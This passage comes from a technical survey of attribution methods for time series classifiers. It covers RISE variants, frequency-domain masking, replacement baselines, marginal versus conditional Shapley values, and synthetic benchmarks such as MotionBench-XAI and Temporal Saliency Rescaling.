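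The third change is that TimeREISE divides each point's total by the number of masks that kept it, instead of by the expected count N × p. If 520 of 1,000 masks happen to keep cell d instead of 500, the original formula gives it a score of about 1.04, and TimeREISE gives it about 1.00. This also removes the false peak in the three-step example, although a step that no mask hides still gets no useful score.

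Finally, TimeREISE rescales each map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The four cells then get 1, 0.33, 0.33 and 0, which are proportional to their Shapley values. This match is partly luck, because if one cell lowered the classifier's score, that cell would get the 0 and the irrelevant cell would look mildly important.

Mercier and colleagues tested TimeREISE on InceptionTime with 17 datasets, using 100 random test series from each. The five rival methods were:

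- feature ablation, which replaces features with a baseline value and measures the change in output
- occlusion, which does the same with a sliding window
- LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input
- guided backpropagation, a gradient method that passes back only positive signals
- Integrated Gradients

The study did not include SHAP or DeepLIFT, so it does not rank the three families against each other. It also left out plain RISE, so it cannot show which of the three changes helped.

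The insertion test reverses the deletion test. It starts from a series of mean values and restores the real points in order of their scores, so a larger area under the curve is better. The areas below are for classification accuracy. Infidelity measures how badly a map predicts the change in output after a large change to the input. Sensitivity measures how much the map itself changes after a tiny change to the input.

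| Average over 17 datasets | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeREISE | 0.252 | 0.751 | 4.686 | 0.053 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.322 | 0.656 | 4.690 | 0.117 |
| Feature ablation | 0.330 | 0.651 | 4.687 | 0.064 |
| Occlusion | 0.334 | 0.665 | 4.693 | 0.064 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.335 | 0.599 | 4.695 | 0.145 |
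| LIME | 0.339 | 0.612 | 4.684 | 0.218 |

TimeREISE had the best deletion result on 13 of the 17 datasets. Mercier and colleagues write that it had the best insertion result on only two, but their table shows 14. It lost both tests on the three longest datasets, with series of 1,543, 2,709 and 4,201 steps. These losses qualify one of the method's advantages, that the time for one explanation depends on the number of masks and hardly at all on the size of the series, while occlusion and feature ablation slow down as steps and channels are added. A fixed number of masks probably gives a poorer map of 4,000 steps than of 100.

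TimeREISE's largest win was on FaceDetection, a set of brain recordings with 144 channels, where its deletion area was 0.008 and the next best was 0.246. The task has two classes, so a classifier that had only lost information would still be right about half the time. An accuracy near zero means the removals pushed the classifier towards the opposite class. TimeREISE found cells whose removal flips the decision, which is evidence of faithfulness, but the deletion area doesn't measure how much information those cells hold.

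The scores in the infidelity column do not distinguish the methods. Six very different kinds of map have average scores within 0.011 of each other, and two datasets account for most of every average. TimeREISE also rescales its maps to a range unrelated to the classifier's output, so they could not be expected to predict changes in that output.

TimeREISE had the best sensitivity score on 10 datasets, and occlusion was close behind on average. Both methods work with blocks of steps, which smooths out small disturbances. TimeREISE draws its masks once per dataset, so the maps before and after the disturbance presumably shared masks. If so, its score excludes sampling noise, the variation between runs with different masks. Mercier and colleagues also measured the average jump between neighbouring steps of the map. TimeREISE had the smallest on all 17 datasets (0.027 on average, against 0.057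 for occlusion), but this follows from its interpolated masks and is little evidence that the map is correct.

Another check replaced InceptionTime's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, for a single sample of pen movements. A map that barely changed would depend on the data rather than the classifier. TimeREISE's maps changed more as more layers were randomised. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) reports the same for RISE, Shapley and Banzhaf values on tabular data and images, with correlations near zero once the whole network was random. Methods that use only the classifier's outputs should pass easily, since random weights change those outputs, so passing is a minimum requirement and only weak evidence that a map is good.

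### FreqRISE: hiding frequencies

For classifiers that rely on frequencies, Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FreqRISE*, moved the random masks to the frequency domain. A Fourier transform g rewrites the series as a sum of sine waves, the mask deletes some of the waves, and the inverse transform turns the rest back into a series for the classifier:

x̂ = g⁻¹( g(x) ⊙ M )

FreqRISE scores each frequency with the same rule as RISE. The classifier still receives an ordinary series, so it needs no modification. With a short-time Fourier transform, which finds the frequencies within each of many short windows, each score belongs to one frequency at one time. Brüsch and colleagues present FreqRISE as the first masking method to give maps in the frequency and time-frequency domains, though *timeXplain* had already hidden frequency bands in 2020 to compute Shapley values.

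The FreqRISE paper starts with a synthetic test. Each series sums 10 to 50 sine waves over 2,560 steps, and its class depends on which of four particular frequencies are present, giving 16 classes. One network was trained on almost clean series and another on noisy ones. Both classified clean test series perfectly, so both must have relied on the four frequencies. FreqRISE used 3,000 masks. It was compared with Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network in proportion to each neuron's contribution. An extra layer converted the maps from these two methods to frequencies.

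| Share of the relevant frequencies ranked at the top | Network trained on clean series | Network trained on noisy series |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 99.1% | 52.4% |
| LRP | 99.1% | 63.8% |
| FreqRISE | 100% | 100% |

Brüsch and colleagues suggest that the gradients of the noise-trained network are noisy, and that FreqRISE avoids this problem because it does not use gradients. The test suits FreqRISE well, because each piece of evidence is exactly one frequency and the masks hide single frequencies.

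FreqRISE's maps were much more cluttered than the others because an irrelevant frequency gets roughly the average output, never zero, which is also why cell d got 1.00. Brüsch and colleagues set everything below the 99.7th percentile to zero, which made the maps about as sparse as those of the other methods without losing any relevant frequency. But that cut-off keeps about four of the transform's 1,281 frequencies, and at most four were relevant. On real data, nobody knows in advance how many frequencies are relevant. Subtracting the average output would remove the offset without a cut-off, though random fluctuations around zero would remain.

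The next experiments used AudioMNIST, a set of 30,000 recordings of spoken digits. One convolutional network recognised the digit and another the speaker's gender. The test removed the highest-scored 5% to 50% of the points, frequencies or time-frequency cells and measured the area under the curve of the true class's probability, so a smaller area is better. FreqRISE needed 10,000 masks per recording, and plain RISE produced the maps over time.

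| | Digit: time | Digit: frequency | Digit: both | Gender: time | Gender: frequency | Gender: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.121 | 0.150 | 0.127 | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| LRP | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.134 | 0.231 | 0.235 | 0.228 |
| RISE or FreqRISE | 0.207 | 0.119 | 0.076 | 0.266 | 0.226 | 0.230 |

RISE over time was the worst of the three methods on both tasks. Its block masks do little to a sound wave whose pitch is present throughout. FreqRISE was the best in the frequency domain, by small margins. It beat the other methods most clearly on digits in time and frequency together, plausibly because a spoken digit is a sequence of sounds. For gender, where pitch alone is very informative, adding the time axis made FreqRISE the worst method.

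The two "both" columns are not quite comparable, because the methods ranked cells from different decompositions of the same sound. FreqRISE used smooth windows that overlapped by more than 90%, while the technique that converts the gradient-based maps allows only non-overlapping rectangular windows.

### Filters instead of deleted frequencies

Setting frequencies to exactly zero can add spurious oscillations to a signal. *FLEXtime* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a recording of a man saying "one". Deleting everything outside 124 to 130 Hz produced spurious oscillations, most visibly in the first third of the recording, while an ordinary band-pass filter of the same range did not. A classifier may therefore respond partly to artefacts when a FreqRISE mask is applied, although the smoothed masks on AudioMNIST should have softened the effect.

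FLEXtime splits the series into frequency bands with such filters and then learns, by gradient descent, a small set of bands that preserves the prediction. It compares itself with FreqRISE on six tasks by keeping only the highest-scored 10% of frequencies and recording the probability of the true class, where higher is better:

| | Random frequencies | Integrated Gradients | FreqRISE | FLEXtime |
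|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digit | 0.207 | 0.604 | 0.858 | 0.907 |
| Speaker's gender | 0.606 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.968 |
| Activity, from body sensors | 0.245 | 0.814 | 0.836 | 0.854 |
| Seizure, from brain recordings | 0.819 | 0.937 | 0.933 | 0.928 |
| Arrhythmia, from ECGs | 0.811 | 0.715 | 0.862 | 0.868 |
| Sleep stage, from brain recordings | 0.289 | 0.714 | 0.638 | 0.746 |

FreqRISE had the second-best average rank, 2.3 against 1.8 for FLEXtime. The ECG and seizure results are weak evidence for comparing the methods, because a random tenth of the frequencies already gives a probability above 0.8. Among the other tasks, FLEXtime was clearly ahead on digits and sleep stages, but Brüsch and colleagues had tuned its filters on this same measure, using separate validation data. FreqRISE can also explain MiniRocket, which FLEXtime cannot do because it needs the classifier's gradients.

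Users still have to decide whether to explain a classifier in time, in frequency or in both, and the gender results show that a wrong choice makes the map worse. Brüsch and colleagues know of no method for finding the right domain, so they leave the choice to people who understand the data. *MIX* (Tran, Doan and colleagues, 2025) avoids relying on a single domain. It builds several time-frequency views of a series at different resolutions and uses them to refine one another. The views come from a wavelet transform, which describes a signal by short patterns of different lengths.

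## What replaces the hidden parts of a series

All three families compare a series with a version in which something is absent. KernelSHAP and RISE put substitute values into the hidden cells, and DeepLIFT runs the network on a complete substitute series. The substitute can matter more than the method. In the four-cell example, a baseline of all ones leaves only 1.0 to divide instead of 2.5, and this changes the map for all three methods:

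| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, zeros | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, zeros | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 |
| RISE (kept minus dropped), zeros | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three methods, ones | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods nearly agree when the baseline is all zeros and agree exactly when it is all ones, but switching from zeros to ones reduces the attributions of b and c to zero. The last row is still correct because it explains why this input scores higher than one whose cells are all 1, and the two inputs differ only in a.

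### Five ways to fill a gap

Suppose a monitor records heart rates of 110, 114, 118 and 122 beats per minute, and an explanation method hides the middle two readings. The classifier still needs four numbers:

| Replacement rule | What the classifier might receive |
|---|---|
| Zeros | 110, 0, 0, 122 |
| Training mean | 110, 80, 80, 122 |
| Linear interpolation | 110, 114, 118, 122 |
| Values copied from another series | 110, 72, 75, 122 |
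| Values sampled given the visible readings | 110, 113, 119, 122 |

Zeros and means are cheap because the classifier runs once per coalition, which is why Papadeas and colleagues used only single-series baselines.

Linear interpolation, which Huang and colleagues use in ShapeX, avoids jumps at the edges of a hidden segment. It removes peaks and oscillations but leaves trends in place. If the segment is a steady rise, the straight line reproduces the hidden readings exactly, so the rise would get a score of zero even if the classifier relied on it.

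Copying from other series fills the hidden parts with values that really occurred. A block copied from one series is consistent within itself, though not with the visible readings on either side. The resulting map depends on which series are in the background set. Kim and Park took one test sample from each of their four datasets and changed only the background set, ten times. KernelSHAP's maps changed the most of the six methods they compared.

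The last rule needs a model of the data. If the data are Gaussian and centred on zero, the average of the hidden values given the visible ones has a formula:

E[x_h | x_o] = Σ_ho Σ_oo⁻¹ x_o

Here x_o holds the visible values, Σ_oo their covariances with one another, and Σ_ho their covariances with the hidden values. For two time steps with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, the best guess for a hidden step is 0.8 times the visible one. For more complicated data, a generative network such as VAEAC (variational autoencoder with arbitrary conditioning) can learn to complete an example from whichever part of it is visible.

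Rules that draw random values can average either the classifier's outputs or the values themselves, and the results can differ. In the four-cell example, suppose b is set to 0, a is hidden, and the draws for a are 0 and 2 in equal numbers. The thresholded part of the score, max(0, a + b − 1), is then 0 or 1, and averages 0.5. If the draws are averaged first, a becomes 1 and the thresholded part is 0. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages the outputs. Papillon and colleagues average the draws and run the classifier once, which takes less computation but can produce a series unlike any real one, since the average of many out-of-step heartbeats is nearly flat.

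### The marginal and the conditional game

The last two rules in the table correspond to two ways of defining the score v(S) of a coalition S. Here x_S denotes the visible values and X_H the hidden ones, which now vary at random.

Marginal game: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_H) ]

Conditional game: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_H) | X_S = x_S ]

The marginal game draws the hidden values from the whole dataset, while the conditional game draws them only from series that match the visible part. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two are the same only when the features are independent, so they differ for any smooth signal.

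Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the marginal game in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* with a small example. Two readings are each 0 or 1 and always agree, and the model outputs the first. When both are 1, the expected output with nothing visible is 0.5. In the marginal game, revealing the second reading leaves the expected output at 0.5, so the first reading gets a Shapley value of 0.5 and the second gets 0. In the conditional game, revealing either reading raises the expected output to 1, because the two always agree. Each reading therefore gets 0.25, although the model never uses the second.

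Janzing and colleagues consider this a defect of the conditional game. They distinguish the patient's real measurements, which depend on one another, from the numbers that enter the program, which anyone could set separately. The marginal game measures an input's effect on the output by setting that number and leaving the others as they usually are. On this view, the shortcut that Lundberg and Lee offered as an approximation was the right definition. Rozenfeld reached the same conclusion in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024). According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for tree ensembles, use the marginal game by default.

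Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. In their first experiment, a logistic regression predicted which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with the average, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking, because the conditional one also credited features that were only correlated with those the model used. An applicant who wants to know why a bank refused a loan based on its model needs values that are true to the model.

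The second experiment used activity measurements for 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that was the sum of 40 of them plus noise. Chen and colleagues fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it could credit a relevant gene that the lasso had dropped. A biologist choosing genes to study needs values true to the data. An elastic net already shares credit among correlated genes by spreading its weights over them, so part of the conditional ranking's advantage came from the choice of the lasso.

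Both purposes arise with time series. An engineer who suspects that a classifier relies on a faulty sensor needs the marginal game, because the conditional game can assign importance to a sensor that the classifier ignores. The conditional game is better suited to a cardiologist who wants to know which part of an ECG carries information about a disease, because that question is about the data.

### Inputs unlike any real series

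The marginal game evaluates the classifier on spliced inputs that may never occur. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, argues that the classifier's output on such inputs has little practical relevance. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to predict "dog" whenever many pixels are black. Blacking out pixels would then distort the explanation of every picture of a dog. The time series models that assigned a flat line of zeros to one class with near-certainty have the same problem.

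In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) compared marginal and conditional Shapley values on synthetic data. Each example had 20 features, all noisy readings of one underlying value, 0 or 1. In the 1% of examples that were outliers, the first five features read the opposite value. An outlier detector classified every example correctly, so the explanation of an outlier should rank those five features highest. Marginal Shapley values failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when the noise was lowest and for two thirds when it was highest. Conditional values failed far less often.

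The splicing itself was the cause. Mixing readings from a "0" example into a "1" example creates the disagreement that defines an outlier, so the detector raised alarms about inputs that the explanation method had created. The same could happen when a marginal rule replaces one ECG lead with a lead from another patient, whose beats fall at different times. A classifier that detects irregular rhythms may react to the mismatch.

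Marginal scores can also be manipulated. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict income from census data, then adjusted it to remove its dependence on the person's sex. The adjusted network gave the same prediction for 98.5% of the data, because other features carried the same information. The marginal value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values hardly changed. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise, a marginal game that only uses filled-in inputs close to the real data. Blöbaum and Minorics, who co-wrote it, had also written the 2019 defence of the marginal game with Janzing.

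KernelSHAP and RISE are more exposed to this problem than DeepLIFT because they build their maps entirely from the classifier's responses to partly hidden series. DeepLIFT runs the network only on the input and the baseline, so when the baseline is a real series, it never runs the network on a mix of the two.

It is less clear how much realistic replacements improve explanations of time series. Meng, Wagner and Triguero (2023), in *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation*, replaced 20% or 50% of the values in test series with zeros, random noise or the output of a transformer trained to fill gaps. An LSTM classifier stayed more accurate with the transformer's values on every dataset except InsectWingbeat, where 57% of the values were missing and the researchers had already set them to zero. This shows that zeros and noise disturb the classifier,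 but not that their lack of realism is the cause, because the transformer had learned to predict hidden values from visible ones and so also restored some of the evidence the classifier uses.

Their own results suggest that the effect on explanations is small. They ran LIME with zeros and again with the transformer's values, and counted how many of the top-ranked values they had to replace before the predicted label changed. With the transformer's values, they needed fewer replacements on 11 of 20 datasets and more on the other nine. A better gap-filling network also made no significant difference to the explanations.

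### MotionBench-XAI

Studies like this one cannot say which map is right, because nobody knows the true Shapley values for real data. MotionBench-XAI, the benchmark by Papillon and colleagues, solves this with synthetic data whose distribution is known exactly. Its five synthetic datasets resemble recordings of body joints, each with three coordinates:

| Dataset | Joints | Dependence between joints | Dependence over time |
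|---|---|---|---|
| gauss | 5 | weak | fades with distance |
| burr (more extreme values) | 5 | weak | fades with distance |
| skeleton | 17 | strong | fades with distance |
| gait | 17 | none | periodic |
| skel+gait | 17 | strong | periodic |

Each series has 16 or 20 steps, cut into four or five windows, and belongs to one of three classes according to the average position of the first joint. The classifiers are a small fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer. The players are windows, joints, or cells that each cover one joint in one window.

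The comparison covers ten methods. Four use KernelSHAP with simple replacement rules: zeros, the training mean, values copied from other series, and values copied from the most similar series. Three are the temporal methods TimeSHAP and two versions of WindowSHAP. The other three use KernelSHAP with values generated from the visible part by VAEAC, a flow-matching network (which turns random noise into data step by step), or a fitted Gaussian model.

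To find the true Shapley values, Papillon and colleagues compute the exact average of the hidden values for every coalition, either overall or given the visible ones, and run the trained classifier on the result. The first kind of average gives the true values of the marginal game and the second those of the conditional game. A method's error is one minus the correlation between its values and the true ones, so 0 is perfect. They grade each method against the game that its replacement rule approximates. With windows as players, the errors were:

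| | gauss | skeleton | burr | gait | skel+gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Copied from other series | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| VAEAC | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian model | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Draws from the true conditional distribution | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

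On the two periodic datasets, VAEAC's error rose to 0.76 and 0.87. Papillon and colleagues conclude that windows are meaningless as players for periodic data because they all contain the same information. When joints were the players instead, VAEAC's error on skel+gait fell from 0.87 to 0.22.

But the problem affects only the conditional game. When every window can be reconstructed from the others, hiding one removes almost no information, so all windows get nearly equal values. The true conditional values varied about a third as much on the periodic datasets as on the others, so small errors hid the differences. The true marginal values varied as much on the periodic datasets as on the others, and copying from other series had its lowest errors on the periodic ones. On periodic data, windows are therefore useless for finding where the information is, but still useful for finding which parts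 of the input the classifier responds to.

Second, generated replacements work well if the generator models the data accurately. VAEAC had the lowest error of the competing random rules on all three non-periodic datasets, with 0.12 on gauss against 0.36 for copied values. This comparison somewhat overstates its advantage. Every random rule averages five draws, and the noise left in five copied series accounts for much of the 0.36, since zeros give the exact marginal answer on data centred on zero. VAEAC also beat draws from the true conditional distribution (0.21), which is possible because its draws are less spread out and so less noisy. Its lead disappeared for cells, where its error on gauss was 0.20, against 0.19 for copied values and 0.14 for the Gaussian model. Copying from the most similar series, which is meant to approximate the conditional game with little computation, did worse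 than plain copying in all 15 combinations of dataset and players.

A generator's accuracy depends on what it has to fill in. Papillon and colleagues hid one player at a time in real data and correlated the reconstruction with the original. On twelve-lead ECGs, the generators rebuilt a missing lead with a correlation of about 0.95, because all the leads record the same heart. When a time window was hidden across all leads, the correlation was 0.05 for VAEAC and 0.10 for the flow network. If a generator fails this check, its replacements are not really conditional on the visible data. Papillon and colleagues advise using a simple replacement rule in that case and interpreting the result in terms of the marginal game.

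The third finding limits comparisons at fine detail, because with 68 cells the true values are themselves estimates from sampled coalitions. Even with 32,768 coalitions, the error for the conditional game on skeleton was about 0.03, roughly ten times the error for the marginal game. VAEAC and copied values both had errors of about 0.22 on those cells, so the benchmark cannot rank them.

The choice of game, marginal or conditional, can completely change a method's grade. With windows on gauss, filling with zeros has an error of 0.00 against the marginal truth and 0.25 against the conditional truth. Earlier benchmarks graded every method against the conditional truth, which penalised marginal methods for estimating a different quantity. The gap grows with finer detail, and on the cells of skel+gait, filling with zeros has an error of 0.72 against the conditional truth.

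The last finding comes from three real datasets: walking recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, ECGs from patients with and without a heart attack, and environmental sounds. The true values are unknown there, so Papillon and colleagues used two common substitutes. Faithfulness correlation measures how well the summed scores of the hidden players predict the fall in the classifier's output. PlayerAOPC removes players in order of their scores and averages the falls. Higher is better for both. With windows as players, the best methods were:

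| | Best faithfulness correlation | Best PlayerAOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, classifier A | copied values (0.96) | training mean (0.29) |
| Walking, classifier B | copied values (0.95) | training mean (0.35) |
| ECG | copied values (0.91) | VAEAC (0.59) |
| Sounds | copied values (0.92) | copied values (0.88) |

The two measures agree only on the sounds, partly because each method is tested using its own rule for filling gaps, so the scores in a column come from different tests. VAEAC's win on ECGs is especially doubtful because the same network could not reconstruct a missing window. The walking results are also weak because the averages include explanations of Classifier A's predictions for one of the three people held out for testing. The classifier was right on only 24% of that person's recordings, which is worse than guessing among three classes.

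### Direct effects and effects passed on through later steps

In July 2026, *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* argued that marginal methods have a basic flaw when neighbouring steps are correlated. The paper claims that they cannot distinguish an early step that affects the output directly from one that matters only because it shapes a later step the model uses.

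Its argument concerns forecasting models and scores averaged over a whole dataset. It compares f₁ = x₂, which uses only the second of two time steps, with f₂ = x₂ + γx₁, which uses both. The paper scores step 1 by how far knowing only x₁ shifts the expected output, then averages the absolute size of that shift over the data. If the steps have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, knowing that x₁ = 1 shifts the expected output of f₁ by 0.8, although f₁ ignores step 1. With γ = −1.6, the shift for f₂ is 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8. The two shifts have the same absolute size for every value of x₁, so step 1 gets the same averaged score in both models.

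The proof doesn't carry over to marginal Shapley values, which is easiest to see for a single prediction. Take the input x₁ = x₂ = 1:

| | f₁: step 1 | f₁: step 2 | f₂: step 1 | f₂: step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift from knowing that step alone | 0.8 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.28 |
| Marginal Shapley value | 0 | 1 | −1.6 | 1 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.56 | −0.04 |

The marginal values recover the direct effects exactly. For a linear model, each marginal value is the step's weight times its distance from the average, as Chen and colleagues show, and correlation does not affect it. The conditional values mix direct and indirect effects, giving step 1 a score of 0.4 in a model that ignores it. Even the first row distinguishes the two models on a single prediction, because the sign is preserved, but it can mislead. With γ = −0.8, the two effects cancel and step 1 gets a score of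 zero despite its direct effect.

According to the paper's theorem, both marginal and conditional SHAP credit the mediated step, but the paper's own experiment contradicts this for marginal SHAP. KernelSHAP gave step 1 a score of 0.00 for f₁ and 0.42 for a model that used the step directly. TimeSHAP and Integrated Gradients also distinguished the two models. ShapTime, another Shapley method for sequences, did fail, giving a score of 1.27 where the correct score was zero.

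The paper's second objection does apply to single predictions. Suppose the two steps are always equal and a third model computes f₃ = x₂ + 0.5(x₂ − x₁). On real data x₂ − x₁ is always zero, so f₃ and f₁ give identical outputs. The marginal values for the same input are 0 and 1 for f₁ but −0.5 and 1.5 for f₃. Both models fit the training data equally well, so which one a network learns is partly accidental. Neighbouring steps of a smooth signal are nearly equal, so they raise the same problem. Merging the two steps into one player removes the difference, since the pair gets 1.0 in both models. Removing this difference is a better reason for scoring windows than the saving in computation.

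Methods that fill the hidden parts with realistic values avoided the spurious scores in the paper's experiment but missed real effects. FIT and WinIT, which replace an input with a draw from a conditional generator, correctly gave step 1 a score of zero for f₁ and f₃. They also gave it a score of zero for f₂, even though f₂ uses step 1.

Asymmetric Shapley values can be used to include indirect effects, for instance to learn how early a warning sign appeared. They allow only coalitions that follow the causal order, so earlier steps always enter first. In the conditional game for f₁, step 1 then gets 0.8 and step 2 gets the remaining 0.2, which credits the early step with everything it made predictable. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) states that the restriction makes no difference in the marginal game, which is true for linear models like these but not in general.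 In the four-cell example with zeros, always revealing a before b gives each of them 1, while the ordinary Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5.

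## Tests on synthetic series with known answers

MotionBench-XAI compares attribution maps with the exact Shapley values of a trained classifier. Most synthetic tests use a simpler reference. Researchers generate series in which the classes differ only in chosen cells, train a classifier, and check whether an attribution method gives those cells the highest scores.

### Planting a pattern and scoring the map

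The usual generator adds two tables of the same size:

x = n + f

Here n is a background such as random noise, and f holds the pattern that identifies the class, with zeros in all other cells. The generator also saves a mask, a table with 1 for each planted cell and 0 elsewhere. To score a map, the test marks every cell above some threshold and compares the marked cells with the mask:

precision = planted cells marked / all cells marked

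recall = planted cells marked / all planted cells

Suppose a pattern occupies channels 1 and 2 of a four-channel series, at step 3 only. A map that marks all four channels at step 3 has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, because two of the marked channels are not part of the pattern. A map that marks only channel 1 at step 3 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5.

The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) covers all thresholds in one number. A random map scores about the share of cells that are planted, so an AUPRC of 0.3 is good when that share is 5% and worse than chance when it is 40%. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, correct for this:

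normalised AUPRC = (AUPRC − planted share) / (1 − planted share)

The two cases then become 0.26 and −0.17.

### The 2020 benchmark

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, ran the first systematic test of this kind on multichannel series. Their 70 datasets combine ten layouts of the planted cells with seven kinds of background, from independent Gaussian noise to oscillating series. Every series has 50 channels and 50 time steps. In most layouts, the generator adds 1 to the planted cells for one class and subtracts 1 for the other.

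| Layout | Planted cells |
|---|---|
| Middle Box, Moving Box | a rectangle of more than 35% of the cells, in a fixed or varying place |
| Small versions of both | a rectangle of less than 10% |
| Rare Time (fixed or moving) | most channels during a short stretch, less than 5% |
| Rare Feature (fixed or moving) | a few channels at most steps, less than 5% |
| Positional (time or channel) | the class depends on where the pattern is, not on its sign |

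Ismail and colleagues trained an LSTM, an LSTM with attention over inputs from different time steps, a transformer, and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), whose filters run along time and mix all channels. They explained these networks with ten methods from Captum, including DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP, Integrated Gradients and Shapley sampling, but not RISE or KernelSHAP. The main results cover only networks with more than 95% accuracy.

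For each map, they marked the top cells that together held 10%, 20% and so on of the total score. They weighted precision and recall by score, so a planted cell with a score of 3 counted three times as much as one with a score of 1. They also replaced the marked cells with new background values and measured how far the network's accuracy fell.

The methods often found the right time steps but marked nearly every channel there, like the map with a precision of 0.5 in the example above. The choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of method did, and no method was clearly ahead. Many results were close to those of a random map. With the LSTM, removing the marked cells reduced accuracy about as fast as removing random ones, whichever method had marked them. The methods with the steepest falls in accuracy mostly had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep fall did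 not indicate a good map.

The same cells were easier to find when a convolutional network with two-dimensional filters treated the series as an image. Its maps separated planted from unplanted channels. Maps for a TCN also became readable when Ismail and colleagues reshaped a 28 × 28 image of a digit into one channel of 784 steps. They concluded that the methods fail when time and channels are both present, but did not determine exactly why.

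For plain gradients, part of the mechanism follows from how a recurrent network reads its input. At every step, the network multiplies the channels by the same weights W, so the gradient for channel i at step t is

∂f / ∂x(i, t) = Σₖ W(k, i) × δ(k, t)

where δ(k, t) is the gradient that reaches the k-th weighted sum at step t. At a decisive step the δ values are large, so every channel with sizeable weights gets a large gradient. In layouts where the planted channels change from one series to the next, the network needs sizeable weights on all of them, and the gradient has little to separate them by. The network also really does respond to the noise channels at that step, so the error is not entirely the map's.

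### Temporal Saliency Rescaling

Ismail and colleagues proposed a remedy that works on top of any attribution method. Temporal Saliency Rescaling (TSR) scores the steps first and the channels afterwards:

1. Compute the ordinary map for the series.
2. For each step, set all its channels to zero, recompute the map, and add up the absolute changes over all cells. The sum is the step's relevance.
3. For each step whose relevance exceeds a threshold, set one channel at a time to zero, recompute the map, and add up the changes again. The sum is the channel's relevance at that step.
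4. Multiply the two numbers to get the score of the cell.

The drawback of TSR is that it has to compute many saliency maps, about T + T(1 − α)N for a series with T steps and N channels, where α is the share of steps skipped in the third stage. A series with 50 steps and 50 channels takes 2,550 maps if no steps are skipped and 300 if 90% are. A twelve-channel ECG with 1,000 steps takes 13,000 if none are skipped.

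A variant that needs less computation zeroes each whole step and each whole channel once, which takes T + N maps, or 1,012 for the ECG. It scores each cell by multiplying one number for its step by one for its channel. If equally important evidence is in channel 1 at step 1 and in channel 2 at step 2, all four combinations of step and channel get the same score, although two of them contain no evidence. The benchmark's rectangles don't reveal this weakness, because a rectangle can be written exactly as such a product.

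The published comparison uses the TCN. Higher AUPRC is better:

| | Middle Box | Moving Box |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Gradient with TSR | 0.399 | 0.335 |

In both layouts, more than 35% of the cells are planted, so a random ranking should have a precision of at least 0.35. The areas come from curves over a few removal levels and are not exactly on that scale, but plain gradients look no better than chance here, and TSR improves them only modestly. The removal results are similar. On Moving Box, the area under the accuracy curve was 95 out of 100 for gradients, so removing the cells they ranked highest barely reduced accuracy. TSR lowered the area to 84.

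TSR did not help SmoothGrad or GradientSHAP. Both add random noise to the input, so their saliency maps change from run to run even when no input is masked, and TSR counts those changes as relevance.

### Retests

In *XTSC-Bench*, Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023) generated 60 single-channel and 60 multichannel datasets with Ismail and colleagues' recipe. They applied gradients, SmoothGrad, GradientSHAP and occlusion to a ResNet and a small LSTM, with and without TSR. For k planted cells, one of their measures is the share of the k top-scored cells that are planted. Another is the share of the total score that falls on planted cells.

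On the top-cell measure, the methods did slightly better without TSR for both single-channel and multichannel data. On the share of total score, TSR improved gradients and worsened GradientSHAP for single-channel series. So the gains reported in 2020 did not carry over in general. All the methods did worse on multichannel data than on single-channel data, which fits the finding about confused channels. But the published averages combine all the layouts and both networks, so they don't show how much of the drop came from marking the wrong channels.

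More recent tests leave this question mostly open. Baer and colleagues' 2025 experiments and a 2026 benchmark of bird outlines, described below, both use single-channel series. Kim and Park's synthetic test has 12 channels, but its overlap score does not separate errors in time from errors in the choice of channel.

### A constant shift is not a temporal pattern

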